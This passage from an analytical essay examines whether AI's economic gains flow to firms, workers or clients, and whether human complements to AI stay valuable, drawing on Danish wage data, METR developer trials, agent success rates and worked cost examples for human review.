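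This argument is convincing about AI models that anyone can rent, but less so about private data. An archive of industry averages could lose its value, because a model may learn similar figures from public sources. An unpublished record of which recommendations past clients followed, and what happened next, is much safer. Wingate, Burns and Barney also overstate the historical pattern. They list chip factories among the technologies that no longer give any organisation an advantage, although few companies can make the most advanced chips. They advise firms to rely on human creativity because, they argue, AI is poor at going beyond its training data. They were describing models of GPT-4's generation, so their advice needs fresh evidence.

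### Who gained from AI in Denmark

Employees may also capture some of AI's value through higher pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the workers' answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including accountants, software developers and teachers.

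Chatbot users' answers imply that they saved about 3% of their working time on average, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing staff. Among those who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences and found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, but they had already done so before the launch. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, so they exclude a 3% rise in pay to match the time saved, but not a 1% rise.

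The workers' own estimates suggest that even less of the gain reached their pay. Nearly 98% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. The average reported effect was a rise of 0.05% where employers didn't encourage chatbot use and 0.19% where they did. The average time saving was 3%, so even a 0.19% rise means that only about 6% of the gain reached pay.

This doesn't show that employers kept the rest. They may have passed it on to clients through lower prices or better work, employees may have had easier days, and some of the reported savings may not have been real. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't tell, because they had company accounts only up to 2022, before firms could have profited from ChatGPT.

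Some workers may benefit by changing jobs. Chatbot users moved to new occupations more often than non-users, and the users who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes did. However, people often change occupation to earn more, with or without AI, so a fairer comparison would be with non-users who also moved.

Workers were much more likely to have used a chatbot for work if their employer encouraged it, though the encouragement may not have caused the difference. About 40% had done so where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with 76% where the employer only encouraged their use and 93% where it also provided training and a company chatbot.

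The table gives the estimated share of chatbot users who said that AI improved the quality of their work, for each of the four combinations of encouragement and training. It covers only employers that didn't provide a chatbot.

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| **Not encouraged** | 46% | 42% |
| **Encouraged** | 54% | 56% |

Training was associated with slightly better results where employers encouraged chatbot use and slightly worse results where they didn't. The interaction is nearly 7 percentage points and statistically significant, so training and encouragement look like complements. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that training without encouragement may aim mainly to prevent misuse. But employers chose their own policies, and encouragement brought in many people who might not otherwise have used a chatbot, so the four groups, one for each combination of the two policies, contain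 different kinds of user. The table includes only people who had used AI, so it doesn't show whether either policy complements AI itself.

### Whether early adopters keep their lead

By December 2024, encouraging chatbot use had little or no effect on employment at Danish workplaces, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This is evidence against a large early shift of business towards adopters, although a firm that uses AI can win clients without hiring.

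Startups that attended workshops on redesigning work around AI earned more than their peers over a programme of about ten weeks, which is too short to show whether rivals would catch up.

*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* reviews a longer-term study by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024), which related firms' investment in AI to their sales, employment and new products. The gains were concentrated in larger firms. This might be because AI is worth more to firms with more data or customers, but larger firms can also more easily afford specialists. The study measured AI investment from employees' résumés, so its results apply more to firms that build their own systems than to firms that rent the same model as everyone else.

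*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* also points out that an adopter may grow by taking customers from competitors. The app stores offer some support for this possibility, since total use of new apps stayed flat while their number rose. If adopters mainly take one another's customers, each may need AI to survive, even if the industry as a whole becomes no more profitable.

To find out whether early adopters keep their lead, researchers would need to track prices and profit margins as rivals adopt the same models. If scarce assets protect the lead, the firms that own them should keep higher margins even after everyone has AI. If competition passes the gains from AI to clients, margins should converge and prices should fall for the same quality of work.

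## Whether better AI removes the need for human complements

In the example of the two consultancies, a better model made one firm's private archive worthless. Better models could do the same to the skills of its staff. The argument that they will has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A firm needs people only for what AI does badly.
2. AI is getting better at those things.
3. Once AI does a task better than a person, the person's contribution adds nothing or makes the result worse.
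4. Complementarity between people and AI is therefore temporary.

If this argument is right, a firm that trains its staff to work with AI will benefit from the training for a few years at most. The premises are all partly true, but they concern people's skill at tasks, not how a firm organises its work.

### Whether firms need people only where AI is weak

Price is also a reason for firms to use people where AI is good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That comes to $528,000 over 220 working days. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower, but a firm that pays list prices has to choose where to use AI, and it will keep people on tasks where AI is only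 slightly better. Price becomes a weaker reason as AI gets cheaper.

A company may also need a person's authority to approve work. The Rundown AI relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude had already done the repair, so the company needed the engineer only to make a decision it had reserved for its staff. A better model wouldn't remove the engineer unless the company also changed that rule, which it can't do alone where the law requires a qualified person to sign.

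Still, most knowledge workers spend most of their time doing tasks rather than authorising things. How long those tasks need human skill depends on how fast AI is catching up.

### What METR's trials found about developers

The best-known evidence that AI can be less useful than people expect comes from METR's randomised trials with experienced open-source software developers. The first ran from February to June 2025. METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began that August, used newer tools and included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

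| Trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later results point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because the second trial missed some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

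A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six, so it saves 20% of the total. If the developer keeps three of those four out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only about 7%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but the conclusion rests partly on interviews, and METR's first trial showed that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

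Even a perfect trial of this kind wouldn't settle the second premise. METR compared developers with and without AI in their existing way of working, which covers two of the four cells. A growing speed-up would show that AI helps developers more than it used to, but not that the work depends less on them.

### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's report is more direct evidence on that point because it measures what agents complete alone. Agents finished 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

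Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at inference code, which runs a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Because success varied this much by task and researchers also changed what they delegated, the overall trend is harder to interpret. If monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of an agent's tasks and inference code made up the rest, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agent didn't improve. The actual rise was twice as large, and better models very likely explain much of it, but the published averages don't show how much.

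A 46% success rate also leaves a person to deal with the other 54%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) stresses that researchers usually measure AI by the length of task it completes half the time, while most work needs far higher reliability. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of work and completes ten-hour tasks half the time. It would complete 3.2-hour tasks 80% of the time and reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes.

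That gap may only delay the replacement of people. The nine minutes would grow to ten hours after about six doublings. Task length doubled every four months on METR's best-known chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), while Margondai and colleagues use seven months. At those rates, six doublings would take between two and three and a half years.

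Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations badly overstate what AI does at work. Naam compares benchmark trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and the comparison implies that their agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. If agents failed at a constant rate over the course of a task, those that finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks should reach 80% on much longer tasks than these. Agents may fail at some kinds of task however short they are, as the results for inference code suggest. If so, success on longer and longer benchmark tasks is weak evidence of when a firm can stop supervising agents.

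AI has also improved less on work that calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added more open-ended tasks, including designing a new test of AI that METR's staff would find useful. Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that models are easiest to train where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

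People's lead in judgement may not last either. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement, and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped to generate key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. The second premise is well supported for work with checkable answers but only partly supported for judgement, and there is no evidence of a fixed limit.

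### When a human check stops paying

Human review is a good test of the third premise because its value depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 80% of errors at $20 per check, also spoils 1% of correct outputs. The table shows the effect of review on 10,000 outputs as the AI improves, first where each error costs $500 and then where it costs $50,000.

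| AI's error rate | Errors before the check | Errors after the check | Net gain per check at $500 an error | Net gain per check at $50,000 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 290 | $15.50 | $3,530 |
| 5% | 500 | 195 | −$4.75 | $1,505 |
| 2% | 200 | 138 | −$16.90 | $290 |
| 1% | 100 | 119 | −$20.95 | −$115 |

For the cheaper errors, the check stops paying when the AI's error rate drops below about 6%. For the expensive ones, it pays until the rate is about 1.3%. Below about 1.2%, the check makes the work worse whatever an error costs, because the reviewer spoils more outputs than they repair. In general, a check reduces the number of errors only if

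e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. If the errors that remain are also harder to see, the limit comes sooner. With a catch rate of 40%, this reviewer does harm once the AI's error rate is below about 2.4%.

The premise is true of a person who repeats or corrects work that the AI does better. This fits the pooled experiments, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A firm that produces ten times as many reports may have more errors in total, but each check by such a person will still cost more than it saves.

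However, the premise doesn't necessarily hold for the person's work as a whole. A firm can send the reviewer only the doubtful outputs, or have the account manager phone the customers whom the AI has identified. The firm also can't know that its AI is wrong 1% of the time unless someone has checked a sample. Checking 200 of the 10,000 outputs would cost $4,000, and the firm would have to repeat the check when it changed the model or took on a new kind of client. That work might occupy one person where the firm used to need 50, so a firm can still need people after most of the jobs are gone.

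### Whether the need for people moves to the next stage

A common reply is that automating one stage of work makes people more important at another. Some evidence for this comes from Google DeepMind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, and found that people remained involved in the parts it had begun to automate. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

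The 88% figure doesn't measure how much human effort each change needed. If all changes took equal effort, removing people from the other 12% would let the same staff handle only about 14% more changes, which would fit the lack of acceleration. But if steering a change takes a minute and writing it used to take a day, staff could still save a huge amount of time. The figure also covers only one point in time, so we can't tell from it whether the need for people is stable or disappearing.

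*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The study surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

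A larger backlog could mean that AI produces more ideas, many of them not worth testing. The bottleneck in testing may also be equipment or the time cells take to grow, in which case better AI wouldn't make scientists' skills more valuable. The survey relies on scientists' own reports of their backlogs and has no comparison group working without AI.

Software teams describe a bottleneck that is more clearly human. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, which sells AI tools, writes that her team's limit had shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on using agents to update scientists' old programs, in which much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. METR's older *Research Update* (2025) helps to explain why. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet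 passed the automatic tests on 38% of real software tasks, but when METR's reviewers read a sample of its solutions, they found none that the project could have accepted unchanged. That model is long out of date, so the figures don't describe current agents, but a program can still pass its tests and be unfit for use.

These accounts show people becoming more important at a later stage of the work for a time, but they can't rule out AI taking over that stage too. The software company that doubled its output, for example, automated much of its code review within the same period.

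Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that human bottlenecks may be less limiting than the reply assumes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

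If AI accounted for the whole 1.9-fold increase, the work it didn't speed up took at most about 53% of the original time, because a larger share would have kept the increase below 1.9-fold. But METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress on clearly defined tasks also may not extend to research with vaguer aims. Google assessed itself with a different measure and found the opposite, so the two results don't show which lab is typical.

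### One skill replaces another in chess

Chess is a useful test of the argument because machines overtook the best players decades ago. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared ordinary tournaments, tournaments between chess programs, and "centaur" tournaments, in which people play with a program's help. Once players had this help, traditional chess ability no longer gave them an advantage. Some still did consistently better than others because they were better at working with the program, a skill that was unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional ability.

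Strong players who relied on a lifetime of chess thus had good reason to worry, but people still mattered in tournaments. The result suggests that a consulting firm should not assume its best analysts without AI will also be its best with AI.

But the new skill has also lost much of its value. Programs have become much stronger since many of those tournaments, and someone who overrules one during a game today is nearly always making a mistake. People can still contribute through preparation, such as choosing and configuring programs. Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so nobody has to decide what the goal is. Knowledge work leaves more room for new human skills, because clients change their minds about what they want, but the study can't show that a new skill will emerge each time AI replaces an old one.

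### When better AI needs less skill and more reorganisation

As AI improves, a firm may need less human skill at a task but a bigger change in how it works. Suppose the consulting firm's analysts finish 20 reports a month without AI, and the partner can check at most 25. The firm could train the analysts to catch AI's errors or have the partner read only the reports that look doubtful. Neither change would affect output without AI. The table shows reports per month with the firm's current AI model and with a better one.

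| | Present model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 22 | 25 |
| Analysts trained to catch errors | 24 | 25 |
| Partner reads only doubtful reports | 22 | 35 |

With the present model, analysts spend much of the time they save on fixing its errors, so training adds two reports. The partner has time to read every report, so a procedure that has the partner read fewer doesn't increase output. The better model makes few errors, and training no longer helps. Analysts could draft 35 reports with it, but the partner can read only 25, which limits output until the firm changes the procedure. As the model improves, the interaction between AI and training falls from 2 to zero, while the interaction between AI and the new procedure rises from zero to 10.

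A manager who heard only that complementarity is temporary might stop investing in both the training and the procedure. In this example, ending investment in the training would be right, but ending investment in the procedure would mean ten fewer reports a month.

In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. They hold this view even though they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a small test of open-ended work, in which agents with thousands of dollars of computing credit tried to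 answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents fell short, but two papers are too few to measure by how much.

The argument about pace is plausible, since few firms have done more than buy subscriptions. But it is only about how long AI's effects take to arrive, so it is compatible with the view that people will eventually add little to AI's work.

Better AI could also reduce the need to reorganise. An agent that could learn a workplace's unwritten rules by watching, as a new employee does, might take over a job without the firm having to redesign the workflow. The firm would then no longer need the old skill either. Agents might also plan the reorganisation, which would make it cheaper, but firms would still have to reorganise.

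No study has yet followed both kinds of complement, training and redesign, through several generations of AI. Researchers could do so by repeating the startup experiment on redesign and the BBVA trial of training with later models. If the benefit of training shrinks while the benefit of redesign grows, firms should shift spending from training to redesign. If both benefits shrink, that would be the first direct evidence that complementarity is temporary.
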